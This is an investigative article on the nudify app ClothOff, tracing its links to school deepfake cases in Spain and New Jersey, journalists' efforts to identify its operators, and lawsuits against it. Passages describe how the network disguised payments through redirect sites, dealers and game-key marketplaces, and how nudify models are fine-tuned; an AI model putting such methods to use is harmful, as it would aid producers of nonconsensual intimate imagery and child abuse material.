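# Who runs ClothOff? The investigations into a nudify app and the actions against it

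## What ClothOff does and how it was linked to school cases

ClothOff is an online service that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Services like this are called nudify apps, whether they run as a website, a phone app or a chatbot. If the person in the photo has not consented, the result is nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). Spanish and US law can treat a fake nude of a child as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even though the body is AI-generated.

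ClothOff became widely known in September 2023, after boys in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, made fake nudes of about twenty girls they knew. A month later a similar case came to light at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, though its link to ClothOff is much weaker. ClothOff's operators did not identify themselves on the site. Reporters at The Guardian and elsewhere, regulators in Spain and Italy, and lawyers for a New Jersey girl have since tried to find out who they are.

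### The service and its prices

ClothOff was running by the summer of 2023. People reach it through a website, a mobile app or a Telegram bot. The most careful public description of the product is in the *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*, the decision in which Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, closed its file on ClothOff. It describes tests that AEPD staff ran several times between March 2024 and May 2025.

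In March 2024 the website opened with a full-screen notice saying that users had to be over 18, could not upload photos of minors or of people who had not given permission, and were solely responsible for the results. Users accepted all three conditions with one click. The tester logged in with a Google account, uploaded a photo and pressed a button, and the site returned an image of the same person naked. The write-up mentions no age check beyond that click and no check of consent.

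The site also told visitors that it kept no data, but the day after the first test, the agency's staff could still open the nude image at ClothOff's own web address, behind a particular user's login. This means that, at least for a while, the operators hold a record that would prove where an image came from.

ClothOff's slogan in 2023 offered to "undress girls for free", and €10 bought 25 images, according to a Euronews report preserved in the AI Incident Database. *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography*, by the open-source investigators at Bellingcat, describes a credit system in which users bought "coins" and spent them on images. Users could get the coins from "dealers", ClothOff's word for sellers who took payment through chats at any hour. Pornographic poses cost extra, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5.

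By May 2025 the free offer had shrunk. The AEPD's testers found that the website asked some accounts for payment straight away and gave others a free "mini bikini" picture. The Telegram bot made users who didn't pay wait 24 hours for an incomplete nude. The bot also let users forward the finished picture directly to other people on Telegram, whereas the testers found only a download option on the website.

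Offering the first image free helps sell the service, but it also lets a schoolchild make one without a bank card. Bellingcat counted tens of millions of visits in four months to ClothOff and three sites that it tied to the same network. Some of the network's Telegram groups had as many as 800,000 followers.

### How the software makes the image

The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties*, which the city filed in 2024 against a group of nudify sites, describes how the technique works. Developers first train a general image model on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, until it has learned which visual features go with which words. Some developers release their model as open source, which lets anyone train a copy further on pictures they choose. This extra training is called fine-tuning, and a copy fine-tuned on pornography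 gets very good at producing it. If the original developer adds safeguards to a later release, the older copies still circulate without them.

A nudify app alters a photo of a real person. It identifies the clothing and the body, then replaces the clothed body with a generated naked one and leaves the face unchanged. The software has no information about what is under the clothes, so the naked body is only a plausible guess, but people at school can still recognise the face.

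The complaint covers the nudify trade in general, with the sites' names redacted, so it is not evidence of which model ClothOff uses. In its decision, the AEPD describes the technology only as "deep learning".

This makes it hard to tell which tool produced a given picture. If many sites adapt the same handful of open models, their output will tend to look alike, and the image files usually carry no mark of their origin. Similar pictures can also come from face-swap tools, which paste a face into an existing pornographic photo and which Podgoršek, in *Sexualized violence in the digital sphere*, separates from nudify apps. She also cites a count by WIRED and Indicator that found school cases in at least 28 countries since 2023, affecting about 90 schools and more than 600 pupils. Linking ClothOff to any one of these cases requires evidence from outside the picture, such as a pupil's admission,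 the history on a phone, a payment, or the operator's own records.

### Almendralejo

Miriam al-Adib, a gynaecologist with a large following on social media, found out in September 2023 that one of her daughters, aged 14, was among the victims of the fake nude images. She went public on Instagram, telling whoever had shared the images that they did not understand the damage they had done or the crime they had committed, and the national press picked up the story. She later told Reuters that the fakes had circulated on WhatsApp since July. El Cronista's *Una fiscalía busca determinar si la creación de imágenes de desnudos* quotes her as saying that many of the girls had kept quiet because they were afraid of being blamed.

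By 19 September, police had received 11 complaints, all from minors, and had identified some suspects, AFP reported. The images had reached at least four of the town's five middle schools, according to Business Insider. Investigators linked at least eleven local boys to making or sharing the images. They also looked into a claim that someone had tried to blackmail one girl with a fake image, according to Screenshot Media's *Spanish town in shock after AI-generated images of naked underage girls*. Early press reports put the number of girls at more than 20, aged 11 to 17, but the court later settled on 20 girls aged 11 to 15.

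Spanish law does not allow charges against children under 14, whose cases go to child protection services. The juvenile court in Badajoz ruled on the older boys' cases on 20 June 2024. According to Sánchez Benítez's *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (2025), the court held 15 boys responsible for 20 offences of degrading treatment and 20 of distributing child pornography, one of each for every girl. It gave them a year's supervised probation, with classes on sex and relationships, equality and the responsible use of technology. Several of the girls had needed psychological treatment, according to The Olive Press's *15 schoolboys get probation for spreading AI-created naked images of girls* (2024).

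In September 2023, there was little evidence the public could check that linked these images to ClothOff. A police source told AFP that "an AI app" was involved but did not name it. A police spokeswoman described the girls' faces on other people's bodies, which would fit a face-swap tool just as well. Euronews named ClothOff without qualification, and Business Insider named it based on other press reports.

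The judgment is much better evidence. According to Sánchez Benítez, who obtained the text, its proven facts list at least two tools, ClothOff's website and a bot whose name looks like an abbreviation of ClothOff's. The boys reached both through links on Telegram. The authorities also had the boys' phones, since the judge ordered that they be factory reset and returned. So the finding probably rests on the phones as well as on what the boys told the police.

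This was an agreed judgment, meaning that the boys accepted the facts and the penalty and no trial tested the evidence. They had little reason to dispute the name of an app, and ClothOff took no part in the case. Sánchez Benítez's account of the ruling also doesn't identify which tool made each picture. Still, the court's findings, the boys' acceptance of them and access to their phones are together strong evidence of a link, far stronger than police statements or press reports.

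The ruling also seems to conflict with ClothOff's own claims. In 2024 ClothOff told visitors to its website that processing images of minors was "impossible". Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* quotes a later statement to Fox News, in which the service said that making CSAM with it was "technically impossible". The ruling and these claims could both be true if ClothOff added a filter after the summer of 2023, but the AEPD's write-up does not describe any test of one.

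In November 2025, the AEPD announced a €2,000 fine against one person over the Almendralejo case. It cut the fine to €1,200 because the person admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors* (2025). The agency reasoned that a face is personal data and that the offender had no lawful basis for spreading it on a manipulated nude.

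Accounts differ on who had to pay the fine. The Irish Times' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images in landmark sanction* (2025) says it was a minor, while several of the Spanish headlines in OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025) say it was his parents. Sánchez Benítez identifies the offender as one of the boys whom the juvenile court had already sentenced, and he wonders whether the fine breaks the rule against punishing a person twice for the same act. The fine adds no evidence about the tool, because it punished the spreading of the images and the agency mentioned only "artificial intelligence" in its published statement.

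In March 2026, the cybercrime prosecutor in the Spanish province of Almería disclosed another case, an inquiry into fake nudes of at least 18 girls at one school. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes of 18 Minors Spark Investigation in Almería* (2026) names ClothOff as the tool. The investigation is still open, so for now this attribution deserves less weight than the one in the Badajoz judgment.

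### Westfield High School

In October 2023 the school district in Westfield, New Jersey, notified parents that their daughters might be victims of AI fakes. Boys at the high school had made explicit images of tenth-grade girls. Singer (2024) reported in *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* that the district said it had immediately brought in the police and offered the year group counselling. WHYY's *Teen girls are being victimized by deepfake nudes* reported that the pictures had gone round a group of friends on Snapchat. One of the girls, Francesca Mani, then 14, campaigned with her mother for new laws and became the public face of the case.

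The link to ClothOff comes from lawsuits. In February 2024, a pupil using the name Jane Doe sued a classmate, identified as K.G., in federal court. *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation* (Moen, 2024) reports her complaint's claim that K.G. "likely" used a certain undressing app, but does not name the app. The complaint partly explains this uncertainty. It says the authorities brought no charges because the police could not use what the school had gathered, and potential witnesses would not talk or hand over their devices. TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024) adds that the complaint blamed public institutions, including the police, for failing the girls.

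By October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey had sued ClothOff, alleging that it turned an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a nude. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that she had first sued a classmate. In that case, he said, people invoked the Fifth Amendment, the US constitutional right not to incriminate oneself, and it became "extremely difficult to get information out of anybody".

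New Jersey 101.5 places the girl in Union County, which includes Westfield, and reports that Mani's family is not involved in the suit. These details fit the case against K.G., although coverage of the new suit does not name the girl's school. Vogt says that confidentiality limits what he can disclose about the first case, so outsiders cannot tell why "likely" became a firm allegation. The allegation may well be right, but it is one party's claim, and no police finding or court ruling supports it. ClothOff's link to Westfield is therefore less firmly established than its link to Almendralejo.

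### Why the search turned to the operators

In both towns the adults soon had a good idea which pupils were involved. Even in Westfield, where the criminal case came to nothing, a girl could name a classmate in a lawsuit and a judge could order him not to delete anything from his phone. But the Associated Press' *San Francisco goes after websites that make AI deepfake nudes* (2024) pointed out that the app was still online and open to anyone when the Badajoz court sentenced the 15 boys. Al-Adib told the agency that she was satisfied with the sentence, but that the "digital giants" making money from such material were responsible too. In January 2024, the European Commission had already written to a Spanish member of the European Parliament that the app "does not appear" to fall under the EU's new online safety rules, because it was not a big enough platform.

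The AEPD's inquiry into the images, which began in September 2023, ended with a fine for one person in Almendralejo. In February 2024, the agency opened a separate inquiry into ClothOff. The website did not identify anyone as responsible for users' data, and the company it referred to changed over time, as did that company's location. The agency asked its Estonian counterpart about one company and was told that public information showed no connection. A domain registration firm supplied the name and postal address of the person who held ClothOff's original domain, but the post office returned the agency's letter because the address was incomplete. A second letter, sent to the company the site then listed, remained "in progress" in the tracking system, and an email to the site's support address bounced. The AEPD closed the file because it could not identify the party responsible.

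## Tracing the operators through payments and company records

In February 2024, the month the AEPD opened its inquiry into ClothOff, two news organisations also published investigations. Bellingcat's article appeared on 23 February. Six days later, as part of its podcast series *Black Box* (2024), the Guardian named people it had linked to the app. Bellingcat used public information, such as domain records, company registers and the payment pages that customers see. Its article sets out nearly every step, so readers can judge how much each one proves.

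### Four services with shared machinery

ClothOff and three other nudify services, Undress, Nudify and DrawNudes, each had many near-identical copies of their websites at different addresses. Bellingcat began by listing these addresses with DomainTools, a service that collects domain registration data, and visiting each one. The designs were very similar across the four services. One Nudify address had an Undress banner, and some Undress addresses forwarded visitors to ClothOff.

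The similar designs prove little, because anyone can copy a web page. A redirect is better evidence, since only someone who controls an address can make it forward visitors. But a partner earning commission on new customers would set up the same redirect, so it doesn't prove that the two services have the same owner.

The servers are stronger evidence that the sites are linked. Some of the sites shared a server with thousands of unrelated ones, which doesn't show a connection. Others were on dedicated servers, which usually have a single customer. On one of these, Bellingcat found 35 domains, with names including ClothOff and Undress, and most of them were active there on the same two dates in 2023. The server also held a copy of an unrelated AI writing website, which the network used to disguise payments. Copycats working separately would be unlikely to end up with this arrangement. It is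 more likely that one administrator set it up, perhaps for several owners.

The best evidence of a shared business is that ClothOff and DrawNudes sent customers who paid in cryptocurrency to the same Coinbase account, "ClothOffAI". Separate businesses often share code or a hosting firm, but rarely a payment account. The payment pages for the four services also used one template, and three of them named the same company, Golden Falcon FZCO, as copyright holder.

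Bellingcat called the four services a "loosely affiliated network", which seems about right, but they may not have a common owner. According to Indicator, the New Jersey lawsuit alleges that several nudify services use ClothOff's API, which lets other sites use its software. Some of the services that appear related could therefore be ClothOff's customers, although this would not explain the shared Coinbase account.

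### How ClothOff disguised its payments

Most mainstream payment companies ban the sale of nonconsensual deepfakes, and many ban adult services altogether. To get around these bans, ClothOff and the related services disguised their sales as something else.

One method was to redirect customers who chose to pay by card to a different website with a harmless name, so that the payment company saw an order from that site. Nudify took card payments through Stripe in this way, and Undress used another processor, 2Checkout. Later redirect sites were disguised as businesses selling flowers and photography lessons, according to CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says* (2024).

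In the other method, ClothOff's dealers gave buyers links to accounts that the website did not advertise. One dealer offered an individual's PayPal account. When Bellingcat asked about paying through PhonePe, an Indian payment app, it received a QR code for a different person's account. The available payment methods depended on the customer's country, and ClothOff changed them often. Each of these transfers would look ordinary to a payment company.

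Video game goods were useful for the same purpose, because people already trade them online in large numbers. ClothOff's customers could exchange "skins", decorative items for games on the Steam platform, for coins on a site called Skinsback. A Telegram bot sent customers to the marketplace IGV to buy a "VIP Member" package from a seller called "AIPhoto". The seller made around 200 sales in a week.

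Bellingcat contacted many of the companies involved, and several accounts closed as a result.

| Company | What the network used it for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| G2A | Selling ClothOff coins as video game keys | Suspended two sellers and said it was reporting them to the authorities |
| Skinsback | Exchanging Steam skins for ClothOff coins | Closed ClothOff's account after the article appeared |
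| Steam | Supplying the skins for those exchanges | Said the trades broke its rules and that it was investigating |
| PayPal | Taking payments for ClothOff through an individual's account | The account disappeared after Bellingcat's enquiry |
| Shopify | Hosting a fake computer repair shop for ClothOff, with payment through PayPal | The shop went offline after Bellingcat's enquiry |
| Stripe | Taking card payments for Nudify | The account stopped working after Bellingcat's enquiry |
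| Patreon | Taking monthly payments for Undress | Suspended and removed the account |
| IGV | Selling image credits as "VIP Member" packages | Did not respond |

These closures did not stop ClothOff from taking payments for long. In December 2024, PayPal told CBS News that it had banned ClothOff a year earlier. If that is right, the ban was already in force when Bellingcat found a dealer offering a PayPal account. PayPal said it shut down accounts for redirect sites when it found them, but ClothOff often created new ones. When CBS looked at the site, its payment options still included PayPal, credit cards and Google Pay.

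The payment firms' records may matter more than the closures, because they usually show who opened an account and where the money went next. Police and courts, unlike journalists, can demand that information.

### The G2A trail, step by step

G2A is a large online marketplace where outside sellers offer keys, the codes that unlock video games. The trail Bellingcat followed from there shows how public records can help identify someone, and the limits of that method.

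In a chat, a ClothOff dealer sent buyers a link to a particular game key on G2A, sold by an account called BestGameSale, and promised them coins once they had bought it. Bellingcat published a screenshot of a dealer sending the link, which is good evidence that ClothOff's own salespeople directed customers to this account.

It is less clear how much of the account's trade came from ClothOff. BestGameSale had thousands of sales and positive reviews, and some of its customers may have wanted the games. Sending buyers to one seller for certain keys suggests an arrangement with that seller, because a dealer who only wanted a key could have accepted one from any shop. The seller might still have known nothing if the dealers took the keys themselves as payment and resold them.

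BestGameSale's profile named a company, Aurora Borealis Limited Liability Company, with an address in Delaware. G2A says it only lets verified businesses sell, so this name is more reliable than one ClothOff puts on its own website. But a verified company can sell on someone else's behalf, and G2A told Bellingcat it knew of such cases involving "third-party agents".

Aurora Borealis used an agent to incorporate in Delaware, a state known for corporate secrecy, and Bellingcat cites no Delaware record of its owner. Bellingcat identified the chief executive from the company's team page and his social media profiles. He is a Russian entrepreneur based in Valencia, Spain, who also ran IBS Tech, a financial technology company. The two companies had almost identical websites, and both claimed G2A as a partner, which G2A denied. IBS Tech also advertised a partnership with Microsoft, which had no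 record of it. These claims make the companies look less trustworthy, but they do not connect either company to ClothOff.

Bellingcat then found a second G2A account, Battlekeys_com, which sold some of the same keys under identical titles. Its profile listed Battlekeys Limited, a New Zealand company. According to New Zealand's company register, the entrepreneur in Valencia held 96 of the company's 100 shares as of 2023. The register is much better evidence of ownership than a job title on a website. The evidence linking Battlekeys to ClothOff is weaker, because Bellingcat does not show a dealer sending a customer to this second account. The matching listings could mean that the accounts worked together or that one copied the other.

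Evidence that did not depend on G2A also pointed to the same entrepreneur. In the spring of 2023, GGSel, a Russian marketplace for game keys, named the British company GG Technology Ltd as its owner. DrawNudes also listed GG Technology. Older GGSel pages named a company in Valencia, and Spanish records listed the entrepreneur as its sole director. According to his LinkedIn profile, he sat on GGSel's board.

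Together, these records are good evidence that a business he led handled money for ClothOff. Bellingcat went further and suggested that he "may be behind the network". That is possible, but the same records could exist if he had sold payment services to operators he did not control, or if somebody at one of his companies had done so without telling him. A record of where the money went after G2A paid the seller would help most to distinguish between these explanations. He and the two companies, Aurora Borealis and IBS Tech, did not reply to Bellingcat.

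### Company names and a fake chief executive

The websites also listed company names, which Bellingcat looked up in official registers. Because the names changed, it checked older versions of the pages too. Itai Tech Ltd appeared both on Undress and Nudify and in Google's stored copies of at least three older ClothOff sites. Bellingcat's researcher later discussed these methods on a podcast with Mantzarlis and Silverman, including how to search the code of old pages in the Internet Archive.

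The British company register showed that Itai Tech's only owner lived in Latvia and had set it up in August 2023 using a virtual office in London. Bellingcat matched her name, date of birth and country to social media profiles of a woman who worked in property investment and had moved to Thailand. GG Technology, founded in April 2022, had a sole director in Ukraine who described himself as the founder of an analytics company.

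During the investigation, DrawNudes replaced GG Technology's name with Sol Ecom, a Florida company. Sol Ecom's Ukrainian owner had also registered a concrete business in New Jersey and a company selling Muslim prayer beads. None of the three owners replied to Bellingcat. Golden Falcon, the company on the payment pages, was in a free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates, where Bellingcat could not look up who had registered it.

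A name in a company register doesn't prove that the person runs a website or receives its profits, because people sometimes lend or sell their names to others who want to stay hidden. Even if Bellingcat found the right social media profiles, it may have found only the owners of front companies.

In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney alleged in a complaint that two of the companies, Itai Tech and Sol Ecom, each owned and operated nudify sites. He also alleged that customers of Sol Ecom's site could buy "coins" from affiliated "dealers", the same words that ClothOff used. This gives Bellingcat's findings some support. But these are allegations, and the city made the one about dealers "on information and belief", meaning that it believed the claim but had no first-hand knowledge of it. The city may also have used Bellingcat's article as a lead, so the two sources are not necessarily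 independent.

ClothOff also presented a chief executive to the public. A blog about AI had published interviews with him and with the "founder" of Undress, and Bellingcat thought both portraits looked AI-generated. The blog's owner said the two services had supplied the photos and his staff had done the interviews by email. He agreed that one portrait appeared to be AI-generated and took down the ClothOff interview.

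Bellingcat describes no technical test of the portraits, so this finding rests mostly on how they looked. If it is right, somebody speaking for ClothOff invented a person to stand in for its management. That would be evidence of deliberate concealment, but it wouldn't help identify anyone. The emails might help if the blog kept them and an email provider had to disclose the account's owner.

By the end of 2024, ClothOff's website listed yet another name, Grupo Digital, with an address in Buenos Aires. When CBS News went there, it found the office of a YouTube channel about politics. An employee said that she had never heard of ClothOff and that the channel had no association with it.

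### The disputed Estonian company

In February 2024, the company named on ClothOff's main site was BS Europe OÜ. Bellingcat matched the address on the site to an entry in the Estonian business register, which listed the sole owner, an entrepreneur originally from Ukraine. Bellingcat's article presented him as one of several people with ties to the network. He did not reply before publication.

He answered a year later, in February 2025, that his company's name appeared on the site "without authorization" and that he did not know how to get it removed. He said BS Europe had never owned the sites or taken money from their users, and he called the people behind them "scammers". He also said he had helped the Guardian identify them, and complained that Bellingcat had made him look like a participant in the fraud by leaving this out.

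Bellingcat added his response to the article and noted that it had published two weeks before the Guardian. The gap was six days, but Bellingcat could not have cited the Guardian's article before it came out. Bellingcat did not say whether it had asked the Guardian about his claim to have helped. It pointed out that he had advertised a meetup about AI projects in November 2023, after he denied any involvement in AI image generation. That is very weak evidence against him, since many entrepreneurs were interested in AI by then.

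His explanation is plausible. A company's name and address are public, so ClothOff could have copied them from a register. The Buenos Aires address suggests that ClothOff was willing to use details belonging to people with no connection to it. BS Europe also dates from 2016, years before ClothOff appeared, so it was not set up for ClothOff. Most importantly, Bellingcat's article links BS Europe to ClothOff only through the text on ClothOff's website. It describes no payment to BS Europe and no server or domain in its name.

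None of this proves his denial is true, though bank records could test it. The owner of a front company would probably say much the same. But the evidence against BS Europe is far weaker than the evidence against Aurora Borealis, whose name was on an account to which ClothOff's dealers sent paying customers.

The register search seems to have worked, since it found a real company and its owner. If there was a mistake, it was trusting ClothOff's description of itself as a lead for the search. The same caution applies to Itai Tech and GG Technology, although in their cases there is at least some other evidence.

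### The Guardian's inquiry

A Guardian journalist spent six months trying to find out who was behind ClothOff, according to a listing for The Guardian's podcast. The inquiry led to Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, a brother and sister from Minsk, Belarus. Bellingcat's article does not mention either of them.

The Guardian described the siblings in its headline as names "linked to" the app, a weaker claim than saying they owned or ran it. According to Indicator, the later New Jersey lawsuit names them as defendants and alleges that they developed ClothOff and oversee its operations. Indicator credits the Guardian with making the connection but doesn't give the evidence for it or any reply from the siblings.

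The lawsuit may not be independent of the Guardian's reporting, because lawyers often use press reports to decide whom to sue. The complaint adds weight to the Guardian's finding only if the lawyers have their own evidence, such as payment records or testimony.

The two investigations also led to different people. Bellingcat followed the payments to an entrepreneur in Spain, while the Guardian named siblings in Belarus. Neither finding confirms the other, but they don't necessarily conflict, since the people who build an app may not be the ones who collect its money.

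The companies don't match either. New Jersey 101.5 reports that the lawsuit names a British Virgin Islands company, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., as ClothOff's owner, but that company does not appear in Bellingcat's article. Perhaps the names Bellingcat found belonged to fronts, or ClothOff changed hands or moved its business to a new company after February 2024. Records from inside the operation could settle this where public registers and payment pages could not. In 2025, Der Spiegel reported on a leaked database and a whistleblower's account.

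## What Der Spiegel learned from leaked internal material

The German news magazine Der Spiegel published two reports on ClothOff that drew on material from inside the business. For the first, in December 2024, its reporters used a database left open online and identified four people as central to the operation. The second, in 2025, added a former employee's account and internal documents.

### The four people in the database

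An internal database can be better evidence than the company names Bellingcat started from. ClothOff's operators had good reason to put false names on a website written for customers, but less reason to put them in the records they needed to run the business.

A name in a database could belong to an owner, a hired programmer or someone who handled payments. Records of who gave instructions or controlled the servers would be good evidence that a person was in charge, and records of payouts would help show who profited. The database also has to belong to ClothOff, not to a supplier or another service that used ClothOff's software.

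A ClothOff spokesperson calling himself Elias told Der Spiegel that he did not know the four people. This does not rule out their involvement, since a hired spokesperson might never learn who owns the business. It is also hard to give his word much weight without knowing who he is, especially as ClothOff had already presented a chief executive who was probably invented.

### Buying up rivals

According to Der Spiegel's second report, ClothOff had bought about ten competing nudify services. The former employee also said that the operators were unimpressed by San Francisco's lawsuit against nudify sites.

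If the report of the purchases is right, the nudify trade has fewer independent businesses than websites. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Lakatos, 2025) reviewed 85 nudify websites, some of which could have the same owner.

The purchases might also explain why Bellingcat found ClothOff and DrawNudes sharing a Coinbase account, if one had bought the other before Bellingcat's investigation in early 2024. ClothOff would control a service it had bought, but services that only use its software through its API, as the New Jersey lawsuit alleges some do, could stay independent. Sale contracts or domain name transfers would help show which services ClothOff had bought.

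The purchases also make ClothOff's size harder to judge from outside. Its main web address received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. These figures exclude the Telegram bot, copies of the site at other addresses and any services ClothOff had bought, so the whole business is probably larger.

The rise in visits fits Der Spiegel's picture of a growing company, but it is weak evidence. Visits to the main address could also have risen because another address closed and its users moved there. Visits also don't measure sales or the number of images made, because one person can visit many times without uploading anything.

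Lakatos estimated that the whole nudify trade might be worth up to $36 million a year. This outside estimate covers many businesses' combined turnover, so it can't confirm an insider's account of ClothOff's own finances, but it does suggest that a leading service could afford to buy smaller ones. Lakatos lists Der Spiegel's work among the earlier reporting that the study built on, but the study also used data from the websites and from third-party platforms.

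### The marketing plan

Der Spiegel also reported on a plan to advertise ClothOff to men aged 16 to 35 in Germany, Spain, France and the UK. The reported budget was €150,000 per country, or €600,000 in all. The plan is not evidence that ClothOff spent the money or ran the campaign.

The plan to attract 16-year-olds contradicted the website's own rule that users had to be over 18. It would also bring in users still at school, whose photos of classmates would mostly show other minors. Spain was one of the four countries, although the Almendralejo case had made ClothOff notorious there in 2023.

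If the plan is genuine and the people in charge approved it, it would be evidence that ClothOff wanted customers whom its own rules excluded. But an employee or an outside agency could have drafted it without anyone adopting it. Invoices from advertisers, or messages in which a manager agreed to the budget, would show that it was approved.

The former employee could explain how the business worked and what the documents meant. But former employees sometimes have grievances, and they may know little about what happened outside their own job or after they left. If the documents came from the same person, they don't independently confirm that person's account. The open database could provide a separate check where it covers the same people or payments.

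### Do the names match?

The Guardian had linked the siblings Babichau and Babicheva to ClothOff, while Der Spiegel counted four central people. The two accounts are compatible, because the siblings could be two of the four, or the two newsrooms could have found people with different roles. Der Spiegel's count alone therefore doesn't confirm the Guardian's names. The New Jersey complaint names the siblings, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right either, because lawyers don't have to sue everyone they suspect.

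Finding the siblings in ClothOff's own database, with signs of what they did there, would be important evidence of their involvement, separate from the Guardian's reporting. Der Spiegel's first report came ten months after the Guardian's article, so its reporters could have known which names to look for, but the article could not have caused those names to appear in ClothOff's records.

The accounts agree most on geography. Der Spiegel described staff in former Soviet countries and internal messages in Russian. These details fit the involvement of a brother and sister from Belarus, but they fit Bellingcat's findings about equally well, which led to a Russian entrepreneur in Spain and company owners in Ukraine and Latvia. Russian is a common working language across much of the region, so the messages make a Russian-speaking team more likely but do little to show who led it.

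## Lawsuits, Italy's order and platform bans

By the end of October 2025, ClothOff's operators faced two lawsuits in the US and an order from Italy's data protection authority. Several technology companies have also banned the service. None of this appears to have taken ClothOff offline.

### San Francisco's suit against 16 sites

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. In *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026) that the idea came from two of his lawyers, both mothers of teenage girls, who had read an article about the problem.

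Chiu sued under California's unfair competition law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practice. He can enforce it on behalf of the whole state, without a victim as plaintiff. To prove that a practice is unlawful, the city has to show that the practice breaks another law. Against every defendant, the city cites California and federal laws against disclosing intimate images without consent. It also argues that the sites are unfair because they do far more harm than good.

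A girl who sues a nudify site has to show which site made her picture, which Chiu said was almost impossible. The city has to prove that each site broke the law or helped its users break it, but it doesn't have to trace a particular picture to a site.

The sites' names are blacked out in the public copy of the complaint, but Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, confirms that ClothOff was one of them. Louk is one of the city's lawyers on the case, though he was writing in his own name. He cites a paragraph of the complaint about "Doe #5" for ClothOff's traffic of 26.9 million visits in six months, so ClothOff's operator was a Doe defendant, sued under a placeholder because the city didn't know the real name. Fortune (2024) also reported that the suit aimed to shut down the tool used in the Spanish school case.

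By these figures, ClothOff was the second busiest of the 16 sites. According to the San Francisco City Attorney, ClothOff showed visitors the question "Have someone to undress?" The same question appeared on a site that the city attributed to Sol Ecom, the Florida company in Bellingcat's map of the network. The shared wording is consistent with Bellingcat's finding that the services were connected, but adds little evidence for it. Itai Tech, another company on Bellingcat's map, is also a named defendant.

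The city made a separate claim about images of children against seven of the 11 original defendants, alleging that they had failed to use available technology to detect photos of minors. Doe #5 was not one of the seven, so the city has accused ClothOff's operator only over images of adults.

The city asked for a penalty of $2,500 per violation and an order closing the sites. It also wanted the order to cover domain registrars, web hosts, payment processors and the companies whose accounts people use to log in. Including these companies could matter most in ClothOff's case, since they can cut off a site even if its owner never comes to court. Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, told KQED that she expected the defendants to dispute whether breaking the law in San Francisco could force them to close worldwide.

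### What the city has achieved

Briver, a company registered in New Mexico, was the first to settle. It agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The payment equals the penalty for 40 violations at $2,500 each, while Briver's two sites had about 5.5 million visits in six months. The ban probably matters more than the money. By then, ten sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, partly because some registrars had agreed to help.

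By February 2026, the city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit. Two had settled, and 11 sites had shut, "at least in California". Chiu expected default judgments, which courts can give when defendants don't respond, against at least three companies, including Itai Tech. The city had attributed four sites to Itai Tech, with more than 56 million visits between them, so an order against it could affect a larger business than ClothOff's own website. But a default judgment wouldn't show who controlled Itai Tech or whether it had ever run ClothOff.

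The city may not have identified ClothOff's operator. In March 2025 it amended its complaint to name owners it hadn't previously known. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* lists ten people and companies, but not the British Virgin Islands company or either of the siblings in the New Jersey suit. The city's announcement of the new names doesn't match them to particular sites, and Chiu's account of who had been served doesn't connect anyone to ClothOff. The second amended complaint also keeps 50 Doe defendants, which is weak evidence because lawyers routinely leave room for people they might find later.

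ClothOff doesn't seem to be among the sites that closed completely. Its main address was still busy in October 2025, four months after San Francisco announced that ten sites were gone. The city has had real success against nudify sites, but none confirmed against ClothOff.

Louk explains that in 2025, California changed its law on sexual deepfakes to cover nudify sites expressly and to let public prosecutors enforce it. This may make future cases simpler, but prosecutors would still have to find an operator or persuade other companies to act.

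### The New Jersey suit

On 16 October 2025, a 17-year-old girl sued ClothOff's alleged operators in federal court in New Jersey. Her parents sued with her, according to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025). The defendants are AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., of the British Virgin Islands, and Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, the siblings in Belarus whom the Guardian had linked to the app. No court has ruled that any of them ran ClothOff.

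India Weekly's *Teen sues 'ClothOff' developer over fake nude images* reports that the suit also targets Telegram, which hosted bots that gave access to the service. Telegram is a nominal defendant, which usually means that the plaintiff includes a company so that the court's order can bind it, without accusing it of the main wrongdoing.

The girl is suing under state and federal CSAM laws and state privacy law. She has to prove that ClothOff made the picture of her and that these defendants were responsible for ClothOff. The earlier suit against a classmate produced little usable evidence that ClothOff made the picture. The public evidence linking the siblings to ClothOff is still mainly the Guardian's reporting.

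She also has to show that the law holds the maker of the tool responsible as well as the boy who used it. ClothOff's terms put all the responsibility on users. US websites often rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects them from liability for what other people post. Louk thinks Section 230 may not protect a site that openly sells nudification, because such a site helps create the image. The girl's lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that existing laws, including product liability law, gave him enough grounds to sue.

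The suit seeks the deletion of the fake images, the removal of ClothOff from the internet, and money for emotional harm and loss of privacy, according to Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*. It also asks the court to stop the company from using the images to train AI. The deletion request has a practical basis, since Spanish regulators found in 2024 that a test image was still on ClothOff's server a day later.

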